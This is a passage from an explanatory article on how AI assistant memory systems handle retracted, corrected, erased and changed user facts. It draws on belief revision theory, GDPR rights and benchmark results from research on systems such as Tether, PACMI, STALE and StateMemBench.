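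The systems did much better when the user supplied a replacement. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. In belief revision terms, the systems are better at revision than at contraction, probably because a new value gives the extraction step something to record. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and the systems often gave it in response to trick questions.

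A system that does act on Ana's request must find every entry that repeats her claim. Searching for similar text will find "User is allergic to penicillin", but it may miss "Don't suggest Amoxil to Ana". *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which several messages together imply a fact that none of them states. The researchers placed 456 secrets in long synthetic conversations, then deleted the messages that disclosed each secret and everything derived from those messages. The assistants became much less likely to reveal the secrets when asked, but the same models recovered 85 to 99% of them when given the surviving evidence directly. When a model chose ten more messages to delete from twenty search results, 39 to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

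Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret, and let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every minimal set of other messages that implies it. A deletion $X$ removes the secret when

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The deletion must include every message in $D$ and at least one message from each set in $\mathcal{S}$. Hansson proposed the same idea for belief bases in 1994 and called it kernel contraction. Each secret had about 16 sets in $\mathcal{S}$, but deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average. These messages were hard to find. With the number of deletions fixed, searching more widely helped more than deleting everything in the original search results. Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets to leave many traces, so ordinary facts should be easier to remove.

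An assistant has an advantage here because its store of memories about one user is small. At 20 words each, 5,000 entries come to 100,000 words, which many current models can read in a single prompt. Retractions are probably rare enough to justify reading the whole store for each one.

After Ana's retraction, the assistant can keep evidence that it would have to delete if the allergy were a secret. If she ordered a medical bracelet and asked her dentist about alternatives to penicillin, the assistant can remember both events because they happened. But it shouldn't use them to infer the allergy again, so it needs a record that Ana withdrew the claim.

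### Why a distant failure goes unnoticed

An entry derived from a claim may share no words with it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using agents that publish software and other artefacts. Such an agent verifies a library before publishing it and remembers the result so it need not repeat the check.

In one of their simulated histories, a library called grouse passes because a model it uses, aspen, passes, and aspen passes because its signing key, onyx, is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice that revokes onyx. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent's search returns the entry recording that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it. It returns nothing about onyx, so the agent publishes a library that no longer passes.

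The rule for passing is

$$\mathrm{pass}_t(v) = \mathrm{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u:\, v \to u} \mathrm{pass}_t(u)$$

Item $v$ passes at time $t$ if nothing is wrong with $v$ itself and every item it depends on passes. Therefore, if an item fails, so does every item that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A more intelligent model would not solve this. Suppose two stores differ only in whether they record that onyx was revoked. If the search returns the same entries from both, the agent reads the same prompt and makes the same decision, but publishing grouse is right in only one case. To be sure of avoiding a mistake, the agent must repeat the check, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

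Wang and colleagues' solution, Tether, records the links between a conclusion and its reasons when the agent writes the conclusion to memory, because the reasons are usually in the prompt at that point. If one of those reasons fails much later, the conclusion is usually no longer in the prompt, so Tether follows the recorded links when the agent reads from memory.

- After each session, a language model reads the transcript and some retrieved entries, then writes new ones. For each verdict, it lists the exact items that the verdict rests on. It may record a pass only if the checking tool returned one.
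- Before the agent answers a request, ordinary software follows the links through the whole store, including entries that the search did not return. If anything a verdict rests on has failed or is unsettled, Tether shows the agent that verdict as "null", meaning that no conclusion currently stands. It does the same if the store mentions a newer version of any of those items.

Tether can withdraw a pass but never changes it to a failure. Under the same rule, Ana's doubt alone would make her recorded allergy null, and the amoxicillin warning based on it would also become null.

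Tether leaves the stored verdicts unchanged and repeats the calculation each time they are read, so a verdict can return once its support is restored. When the researchers stored the nulls instead, the agent published 2.0% of the affected items, up from 0.3%. The writing model was reading values that had not appeared in any session, and it missed more of the original failures.

The main test used 60 simulated histories. The table covers the items that failed because of something they rested on.

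| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts (Tether without the links) | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, the engine behind Zep | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the error rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. When the agent accepted or rejected outdated passes without checking them, it published 645 of 657 if its prompt contained nothing about the failure. It published 199 of 318 if the prompt mentioned the failure, so it often didn't connect the failure to the pass. Showing the whole store to both the writing model and the agent reduced the overall error rate only to 25%.

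A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than plain facts mainly because the agent rechecked most items. An assistant can't do this as easily for Ana, since rechecking her allergy means asking her or sending her for a test. Another cautious policy, withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks. An assistant following that policy would doubt what it remembers about Ana's diet because she had doubts about her allergy.

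### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main test, the user stated what each item was based on in the same message that asked for the check. In another 20 histories, Wang and colleagues sometimes moved this information to a separate session. The share of affected items that the agent published with Tether rose from 0.6% to 9.4% when the information came one checking session earlier. The share was 22.1% when the information came two sessions later, although that figure comes from few histories.

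Missing links caused almost all of these errors. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at 2 to 3% because the agent checked nearly everything.

Tether also depends on the model that writes the entries. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, the agent published 30% of the affected items. About half of these errors came from missing links and the rest from failures the model never recorded. The model left out 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, which is how people often mention corrections.

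All of these tests concern software, research outputs and manufactured parts, not personal facts. Artefacts have names and version numbers, and the simulated users stated every dependency explicitly. People rarely state dependencies when they talk about themselves. Ana might say in March that she always asks for erythromycin, and explain only in May that this is because of penicillin. Tether performed worst on this order of events. The amoxicillin warning should be easier to handle, because the assistant draws that conclusion itself and probably has the allergy entry in its prompt when it does so.

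### Marking claims as doubtful

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory one of four states, rather than just "believed" or "unsettled". It ranks the states by the priority they get when it answers a question about the present. Six of its seven authors also worked on Tether.

| State | Meaning | Adjustment to search score for questions about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support an answer | +0.12 |
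| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms, concludes that the hotel suits a trip, and decides to book it. Then it learns that the hotel is sold out. In PACMI, a language model classifies the news as an update to the first memory, which becomes "superseded". Software then follows the links from that memory and marks the conclusion it supported as "needs verification" and the decision that used the conclusion as "historical only". If several paths lead to the same memory and assign it different states, PACMI keeps the state furthest from active.

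"Needs verification" suits Ana's amoxicillin warning well, because the assistant would then check the warning before relying on it. But the cascade starts only when new evidence updates or contradicts a memory. Ana's statement that she is no longer sure does neither, so PACMI would need another category for this kind of withdrawal.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks the question for outdated assumptions. Without it, errors on the 100 questions containing such assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Removing only the cascade raised total errors from 3 to 11, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

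The cascade had little chance to help on this benchmark. Each case had only six earlier memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the new evidence was nearly always in the prompt anyway. In Tether's tests, the links made a large difference because the failure was often missing from the prompt. Annotators also supplied PACMI's dependency links, so the result doesn't show that a system could extract them from conversation.

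*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) describes a verifier that checks the assistant's next statement rather than the memories it reads. A language model classifies each message in the conversation as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, undermining or revising a claim. Software uses these labels to record what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. Before the assistant makes a statement, the verifier finds the record for that claim and follows its links. It accepts the statement only if every record it reaches still stands, and rejects any statement that has no record. This could stop the assistant from repeating the amoxicillin warning even if the model had picked it up from an old chat. However, the model's sentence must first be matched to the right record, which is the paraphrase problem again.

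In 64 scenarios with correct links supplied, following the links all the way found every affected claim in all 64, while checking only direct dependents did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, so a capable model can do the reasoning when it has the whole chain.

The verifier also helps models answer questions about facts that change. On a test where later entries replace over a third of the facts, it raised a small model's accuracy on simple questions from 46% with ordinary retrieval to 98%. The gain was much smaller on long open-domain conversations, which are closer to an assistant's. When a relevant premise had changed, the average score was 0.249 with the verifier and 0.202 with ordinary retrieval. When no premise had changed, ordinary retrieval did slightly better, at 0.353 against 0.347.

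Building the map is probably the weak point. In a 13-turn test conversation between engineers, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of cases. Newer models may do better, but if a model misses a revision, the assistant will keep treating the withdrawn claim as valid.

### Withdrawing too much

If the amoxicillin warning also rests on a doctor's instruction about another medicine, it should remain despite Ana's doubts about the allergy. But if both reasons are on its list of links, Tether withdraws the warning, because Tether requires everything on the list to stand. That rule suits software, where one revoked key is enough to make a library fail, but it is wrong for a conclusion with two independent reasons.

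The method of He and colleagues flags every recorded dependent of a withdrawn premise, even one that still has enough support, although they write that it "flags exactly the conclusions that lose support". It would leave the warning unflagged only if the doctor's instruction were recorded as a separate argument for the same claim. PACMI's cascade doesn't check for remaining support either, and its benchmark could not reveal the problem, because every memory downstream of a change was supposed to lose its active status. Doyle's truth maintenance system avoided this error by storing each independent reason as a separate justification.

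An assistant could instead ask the language model whether enough support remains. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with ten open-weight models (this is not the Park who wrote Kumiho). In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. At first candidate B has priority, and every model chooses B. When the user then withdraws the statement about priority, the answer should change only if another candidate has the highest score.

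The table shows the average percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal. FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference, and bAbI tests whether a model can track changing situations.

| Task | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, with brief reasoning | Should stay, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 93.1% | 46.7% | 91.8% | 74.5% |
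| FOLIO | 81.3% | 30.9% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ProofWriter | 42.3% | 28.6% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| bAbI | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.1% | 79.8% |

When the right answer on the candidate task still had support, models that answered directly dropped it more than half the time. Some of the written reasoning shows how this can happen. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, the model excluded that candidate and compared only the others. It treated the loss of one reason for a conclusion as evidence against it, which is close to asserting the opposite.

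The pattern doesn't always hold, since direct answers on bAbI were worse when the answer should change. The models tested are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may do much better.

Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by only 3 points on average. Fine-tuning on examples from the same dataset raised it by 32 to 53 points, but the gain was mostly specific to that dataset. Training on the candidate task improved results on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points. Park and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models learned to reassess evidence or just the patterns of each task.

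Withdrawing too much would remove a warning that protects Ana from a drug interaction. It would also make memory less useful, because she would have to repeat things she had already said.

The cost grows quickly when a system doesn't know which reasons it used. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, assume that each derived entry depends on everything in the prompt when the model wrote it. If an entry depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the entry survives with probability of about

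$$(1-p)^f$$

If each entry depends on four messages, deleting 1% of messages should remove about 4% of entries, and it removed 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions, a typical entry depended on more than a hundred messages, and the same deletion removed 73% of entries.

The system can then have the model recreate the lost entries from the remaining messages. In the tests, this restored the quality of later answers but required one model call for each affected session or group of messages. It would also handle Ana's second reason, because the model could derive the amoxicillin warning again from the doctor's instruction.

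### Correction, erasure and the archive

In June, Ana asked the assistant to stop treating a claim about the allergy as fact. She could also have asked it to erase everything about the allergy. The assistant should treat old entries differently for each request.

After a correction, the assistant may still need the withdrawn memories to explain its earlier advice or to undo the change. In PACMI's tests, a method that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for agents that rejoin a team after an absence, in which rejected memories may stay in an audit store but the returning agent can't use them as premises. This would suit Ana's correction, but it would not satisfy a request for erasure.

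The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats correction and erasure as separate rights. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Under Article 5, accuracy depends on what the company uses the data for. The attributed entry "In February, Ana said she is allergic to penicillin" is accurate whether or not she is allergic, so a note that she later withdrew the claim may be enough. The entry "User is allergic to penicillin" needs correcting if a test shows that she isn't.

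Article 18 may be more useful while the accuracy of data is still in dispute. The person disputing it can require a company to restrict its use of the data while it checks them. The company may still store the data but, with limited exceptions, may not use them in any other way. This resembles Tether's treatment of unsettled verdicts.

Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. There are exceptions, such as for records that another law requires the company to keep, but wanting a complete audit trail isn't enough by itself. A system like Kumiho, which archives every version, would need a way to erase some of them.

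Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has applied these rights to AI agents in a guide. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD regards persistent memory as a significant compliance risk and expects companies to design it to allow access, correction and erasure. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that a company must be able to find everything a request covers. APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* adds that this includes prompts and other intermediate material containing personal data.

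To erase a claim, a company must therefore also delete the entries derived from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing the matching content and every later message derived from it, and proposes using recorded provenance to find those messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes a deletion request that doesn't reach every derived layer as only a "retrieval edit". It also finds that current assistants' public controls reveal little about where derived memories came from.

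Even deleting a single entry can leave copies behind. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. Their own system, Linera, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of the entries it came from. When a user deletes a message, Linera makes that message's key impossible to compute, so everything derived from the message becomes unreadable, including copies in backups. In a test with 71 deleted secrets, an attacker who had every file and the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. If the user repeated the secret in another message, deleting the first message doesn't make the other unreadable.

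Jarin and colleagues audited commercial assistants and found that average disclosure rates after complete deletion ranged from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. They recommend that regulators apply existing deletion rights to memory and require that deleted information no longer affect an assistant's answers or actions.

A company can't reliably erase derived entries without provenance records to trace them. But those records can contain personal data too, and Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the AEPD's warning that excessive logs create risks of their own. The record "Ana withdrew her penicillin claim in June" still reveals that she once made the claim. The assistant can keep that record after a correction and use it to avoid inferring the allergy again from the bracelet. If the claim is erased instead,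 that record must also be deleted, so the system has to remove enough of the remaining evidence to prevent the assistant from inferring the allergy again.

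## Telling a correction from a change in the user's life

Ana's doubts about her allergy concerned a claim that may never have been true. Other claims are true when she makes them and become false later. If she writes "I was never vegetarian", the assistant should change its beliefs about the past and the present, but if she writes "I'm no longer vegetarian", it should change only its beliefs about the present. A system that overwrites the old entry ends up with the same store in both cases, so it can't tell her later which she said.

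### Revision and update

Revision changes beliefs about a world that has stayed the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that a changing world calls for a different operation, *update*, with different postulates. They give the example of telling a database to raise Joe's salary by 5%.

Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, writes out their best-known example in symbols. Through an open door, you see that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and the light is too poor to tell which. Let $b$ stand for "the book is on the table" and $m$ for "the magazine is on the table". Your belief set is

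$$K = \mathrm{Cn}\big((b \wedge \neg m) \vee (\neg b \wedge m)\big)$$

You then tell a robot to make sure the book is on the floor, and it does. The new claim, $\neg b$, contradicts nothing in $K$, so the AGM postulates require you to add it and keep everything else. That includes the belief that exactly one of the two is on the table, so you would conclude that the magazine is there, although the robot may have just removed the only thing on the table.

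An update instead works out what the robot would have done in each situation you considered possible.

| Situation before | Revision by $\neg b$ | Update by $\neg b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the table, magazine on the floor | Ruled out | Both are now on the floor |
| Magazine on the table, book on the floor | Still possible | Nothing has changed |
| What you believe afterwards | The magazine is on the table | The book is on the floor; no view on the magazine |

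Revision would be right if you had learned that the thing you saw wasn't the book. The same difference arises when an assistant knows that Ana avoids either eggs or dairy, but not both. If she mentions that she never avoided eggs, the assistant should conclude that she avoids dairy. If her doctor tells her to eat eggs from now on, whatever she did before, and she complies, she may now avoid neither.

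Write $[K]$ for the possible worlds that fit the beliefs in $K$, and $K \diamond p$ for the update of $K$ by $p$. Then

$$[K \ast p] = \min([p], \le_K) \qquad\qquad [K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min([p], \le_w)$$

Revision uses one plausibility ordering for the whole belief set and picks the most plausible worlds where $p$ is true. Update uses a separate ordering for each world $w$ that the beliefs allow, picks the worlds closest to each $w$ among those where $p$ is true, and combines the results.

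| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The new claim contradicts nothing | The agent keeps all its old beliefs (Vacuity) | The agent may lose some of them |
| The old beliefs were inconsistent | A consistent new claim restores consistency | The beliefs stay inconsistent |
| The agent is unsure which world it is in | It may use the new claim to rule out some of the worlds | It must change each world separately (the postulate U8) |

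*Belief Revision and Rational Inference* points out that U8 is inconsistent with the AGM postulates, so no operation can satisfy both sets of postulates. The book and magazine can be used to prove this. Suppose an agent satisfies both sets. In the original example, Vacuity leaves only the world with the magazine on the table. U8 then implies that an agent who was certain that only the book was on the table, and learns that it isn't there, must conclude that the magazine is. Now suppose the agent starts out believing that the magazine is on the floor and the book could be in either place. When it learns that the book isn't on the table, Vacuity leaves only the world with both on the floor. U8 then implies that the agent who was certain that only the book was on the table must conclude that the magazine is on the floor, which contradicts the first conclusion.

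The update postulates also permit odd results. Aravanis proves that some operators satisfy all of them and still yield a world where the magazine is on the table, because the postulates allow an ordering to rank that world as the closest. The proposed remedy is a relevance condition, which requires that a change to a world leave everything unrelated to the new information as it was. With this condition, Ana's return to eating fish can't affect what the assistant believes about her allergy.

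### Why Ana's message is still a revision

Lang (2007), in *Belief Update Revisited*, gives a good reason to doubt that "I'm no longer vegetarian" calls for update, even if "I was never vegetarian" calls for revision. Suppose you know that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and you see Bob walk out. Bob was there, so Alice wasn't, and you should conclude that the office is now empty. Update can't reach this conclusion because it handles each possible world separately, including the one where Alice was in and Bob was out, and never uses your observation to rule that one out.

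Lang argues that update describes an action whose outcome you don't observe, such as an instruction to a robot that never reports back. Ana's statements to her assistant are observations, and they can reveal something about the past. Revision can handle a changing world as long as each claim has a time attached, because AGM theory requires only that the language stay fixed.

Let $V_1$ mean that Ana was vegetarian in March 2025, when she first said so, and $V_2$ that she is vegetarian in November 2026. The assistant believes $V_1$, and it believes $V_2$ only because it assumes that diets persist ($V_1 \leftrightarrow V_2$). Her two possible messages are now ordinary revisions:

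$$\text{"no longer"}:\ V_1 \wedge \neg V_2 \qquad\qquad \text{"never"}:\ \neg V_1 \wedge \neg V_2$$

The first makes the assistant give up the assumption of persistence, and the second makes it give up the original claim.

People often don't say whether they are correcting a record or reporting a change. A user who says "I'm not vegetarian" asserts only $\neg V_2$, so the assistant has to drop either $V_1$ or persistence, and should drop whichever is less entrenched. People change their diets more often than they misreport them, so here it should drop persistence. If Ana's stored birthday is in April and she now says it is in May, the stored date was wrong, because birthdays don't change. The clinic's letter is harder to classify, since some people who report a penicillin allergy never had one and others outgrow it. The difference hardly matters for her next prescription, but it matters for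 deciding whether her childhood records were mistaken.

### Storing two times for each claim

A database can tell a correction from a change in the user's life by recording two kinds of time. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines *valid time* as the period when a fact was true in the world and *transaction time* as the period when the database held it as a current record. Each period has a start and an end, and an empty end means the period is ongoing. According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Zep's engine, Graphiti, keeps both timelines. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti marks the old one as invalid instead of overwriting it.

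Suppose Ana said "I'm vegetarian" on 10 March 2025 and sends one of the two messages on 10 November 2026. The table shows what a two-clock store should contain afterwards.

| Message | Claim | True from | True until | Recorded | Record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm no longer vegetarian" | Vegetarian | 10 March 2025 or earlier | Open | 10 March 2025 | 10 November 2026 |
| | Vegetarian | 10 March 2025 or earlier | 10 November 2026 or earlier | 10 November 2026 | Open |
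| | Not vegetarian | 10 November 2026 or earlier | Open | 10 November 2026 | Open |
| "I was never vegetarian" | Vegetarian | 10 March 2025 or earlier | Open | 10 March 2025 | 10 November 2026 |
| | Not vegetarian | Always | Open | 10 November 2026 | Open |

In December 2026, Ana asks, "What did I eat last year?" If she had said "no longer", the assistant should answer that she was vegetarian in March 2025 and that it doesn't know exactly when she stopped. If she had said "never", it should answer that she wasn't vegetarian, although she had told it she was. In either case, it has no basis for naming particular meals. If she asks why it kept suggesting lentils last winter, it should answer that its records listed her as vegetarian at the time. This answer depends on the recorded times, so it is the same after either message.

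Software can have these columns and still fill them in incorrectly. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for agents, a replaced fact stops being valid when the new one enters the store. After "I was never vegetarian", this rule would record that Ana was vegetarian until 10 November 2026, which turns her correction into a change of diet. The graph-native store has the opposite problem. An update closes the old version's transaction time but not its valid time, and the new version's valid time usually starts on the date of the conversation. After "I'm no longer vegetarian", the current record would contain nothing about 2025, and the old version would look like a withdrawn mistake.

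The conversation date is also the wrong start of valid time whenever Ana talks about the past. If she uploads a clinic letter in December about a test in August, the result has been true since at least August. If she uploads a letter from 2019 tomorrow, it would be the newest item in the store, even though the facts in it would be among the oldest.

### Reading the records back

Marking a fact as invalid helps only if the search uses that marking. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti correctly invalidated the old fact in 157 of 179 replacements, but that its default search still returned invalidated facts. With that default search, Graphiti scored 0.347, lower than a store that simply kept everything. Changing the search to use Graphiti's own markings raised the score to 0.833, and the model that answered from the search results improved from 0.593 to 0.893.

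*StaleBench* also tested ERASE, a method that edits the store directly. When a new statement arrives, a model looks at the five most similar entries and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. ERASE scored slightly higher (0.853), but for 13% of the facts, the search results contained no version because the model had deleted facts about people or things that the new statement never mentioned. Marking an entry as invalid is safer because the system can undo it.

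*Ground Truth First* (2026) compared ways of presenting history to the model and unexpectedly found that plain sentences worked better than separate dated records. An entry such as "Ana eats meat; she was vegetarian until 2026" puts the old value next to the new one, so the model doesn't have to combine several rows. With this kind of entry, models answered 79 of 81 questions correctly. Software can still keep the dated rows and write such sentences from them.

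The same study describes an error that could easily affect Ana. The system had filed a permanent allergy under "health state", a slot that holds one current value. When the user caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. The replacement rule worked as designed, but a person can have both an allergy and a cold. Only 75% of the test facts were placed in the expected category for how quickly they change, so this kind of misfiling may not be rare. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes retiring a fact only when a newer one fills the same slot, and keeping the original observation. This prevents facts from being deleted without a replacement, but the cold would still have replaced the allergy because both were filed in the same slot.

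### When the newest statement should win

When a user's stated preferences conflict, the assistant should usually follow the newest one, because the user is the authority on what they like and most requests concern what they want now.

The rule fails when the newest mention of something isn't a statement about the present. "I'd kill for a steak" is a joke, "if I ate meat, what would go with this wine?" is a hypothetical, and eating fish during a week's holiday is temporary. When Ana writes "As I'm allergic to penicillin" after the test, she is repeating it by mistake, out of habit. An assistant that compares only dates would replace a better entry with each of these.

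Even a reminder that a preference is out of date can lead an assistant to use it again. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested dialogues in which a user changes a choice and later mentions the old one. In one group of 600 dialogues, a Qwen model gave the current choice only 74 times. Rewording the late mention to say that the old choice was "no longer current" raised this to 375, about the same as removing the old value altogether (374). Stating in the question that later mentions of earlier choices aren't updates helped GPT-4o, which got 532 right, but not Qwen, which got 44. An assistant that puts an old value in the prompt should therefore label that value as old rather than rely on a general instruction.

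It also matters whose preference a message expresses. In a test from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who has "really gotten into jasmine tea lately" either buys more for herself or buys some as a birthday present for her sister, then asks what to get for herself at the weekend. Both models that wrote memories recorded the gift correctly in all ten cases. Under the benchmark's answer key, the assistant should suggest something completely new after the gift. This seems too strict, because the user had already said she liked the tea, and buying it for someone else doesn't change that.

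*MEMOIR* (2026) adds a check before one memory replaces another. The two must be very similar in meaning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85) and show signs of negation or contradiction. A model then judges the pair under three differently worded prompts, including one that tells it to look for ways both could be true. More than 60% of the verdicts must favour replacement, which means at least two of the three. The system only retires the old memory, so it can restore it later. The check should stop many jokes and gifts from overwriting real preferences. However, it considers only similar pairs, so it misses the many important changes that don't resemble the memory they affect.

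Zep and Graphiti use timestamps to settle conflicts and, as *MoM* points out, cannot leave one unresolved. If Ana ordered a chicken dish without comment, the assistant should be able to wait for more evidence before closing the old entry.

### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant that an old fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice anyway. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so a search for contradictory sentences won't find the conflict.

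The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, in which the old and new messages appear among unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the new message concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the leg and the commute. Tether, the system that follows recorded links, wouldn't help with these indirect changes unless it had already linked the two attributes, such as the user's cycling and their health.

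Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that a good assistant would answer based on the user's new situation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for changes to the same attribute and then for knock-on changes. The full history was too long for GPT-4o-mini to read at once, so the researchers removed some unrelated conversations when testing it without a memory system.

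| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, whole history | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
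| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Even the best model usually went along with false assumptions that it could identify as false when asked directly. Users often build outdated assumptions into their requests. For example, if Ana's partner asks on her account for "another week of Ana's vegetarian lunches", the assistant may write a vegetarian menu even if it has stored her change of diet.

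Retrieval was only part of the problem. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it was still true. Even when it had that evidence, it gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions that assumed the old fact. The problem began when LightMem stored the new message. The old evidence was among the three most similar entries 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

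CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, makes this decision as each conversation arrives. It looks for older entries that the new information could affect, even on other topics, and decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains on ordinary requests were much smaller, so an assistant can store the right status and still fail to apply it to a request such as planning a commute.

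Systems that doubt old memories too readily probably score too well on *STALE*, because every scenario contains a real change. An assistant that treated all old memories as expired would pass many of the tests. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one example, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot in the dry heat. This is meant to show that they no longer live there, but they might be on holiday. The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and would presumably do better with a current one.

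Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises a December 2026 paper in which nine models answered 27,720 items about users' preferences. The models were nearly perfect when the user stated a change openly, but caught only 2.2 to 13.3% of changes that an event implied, compared with 93.3% for people. This was below chance, so the models were choosing the outdated preference rather than guessing. Some models worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it.

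An AI wrote Barlark's article, so its exact figures may be unreliable, but *STALE* reports a similar pattern. The scores also depend heavily on how the task is presented. Framing it as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but also made the models start overriding preferences that users had stated explicitly. An instruction to look harder for changes could therefore make an assistant conclude that Ana is no longer vegetarian because she moved to a town known for its barbecue.

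#### Keeping track when the change is stated

Memory systems face obstacles besides inference. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, in which the conversation states every change and dependency. For example, a research team says that it needs 5 external annotators because it has 1,600 annotators in all, and later the total changes. The benchmark's 234 scenarios cover research, shopping and personal finance. A program replays the events to compute each correct answer. It also computes the answers that various shortcuts would give, such as using the latest mention or the most frequent value, so a wrong answer can suggest which shortcut a system took. Unlike *STALE*, StateMemBench includes scenarios in which the old answer remains correct, to catch systems that update too readily.

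With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer only 20.5% of the time, and reading the whole conversation did so 14.9% of the time. Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, which marks replaced facts and flags anything that depended on them for rechecking, reached 36.3%. Adding a lighter version of it to six existing systems raised their scores by 32 to 67 points. At least one of those systems must then have scored 67% or more, far above StateMem's score, so the two results probably come from different conditions. A control that added the same amount of text without the structure showed that 15 to 32 of those points came from tracking the state.

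Larger models and larger memories may not solve this. *Supersede* (2026) found that strong models read updated text well but often discarded the current value or failed to overwrite the old one when they had to choose what to keep in a limited memory. Increasing the size of the model or the memory did not close this gap, but training a small model specifically on such decisions nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases.

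### Expiry dates and decay

Some changes need no announcement because the original claim included an end date. If Ana says "I'm off dairy this week," the store can fill in the "true until" column immediately. Letting the claim expire next week is consistent with the evidence, because the end date is part of what she said.

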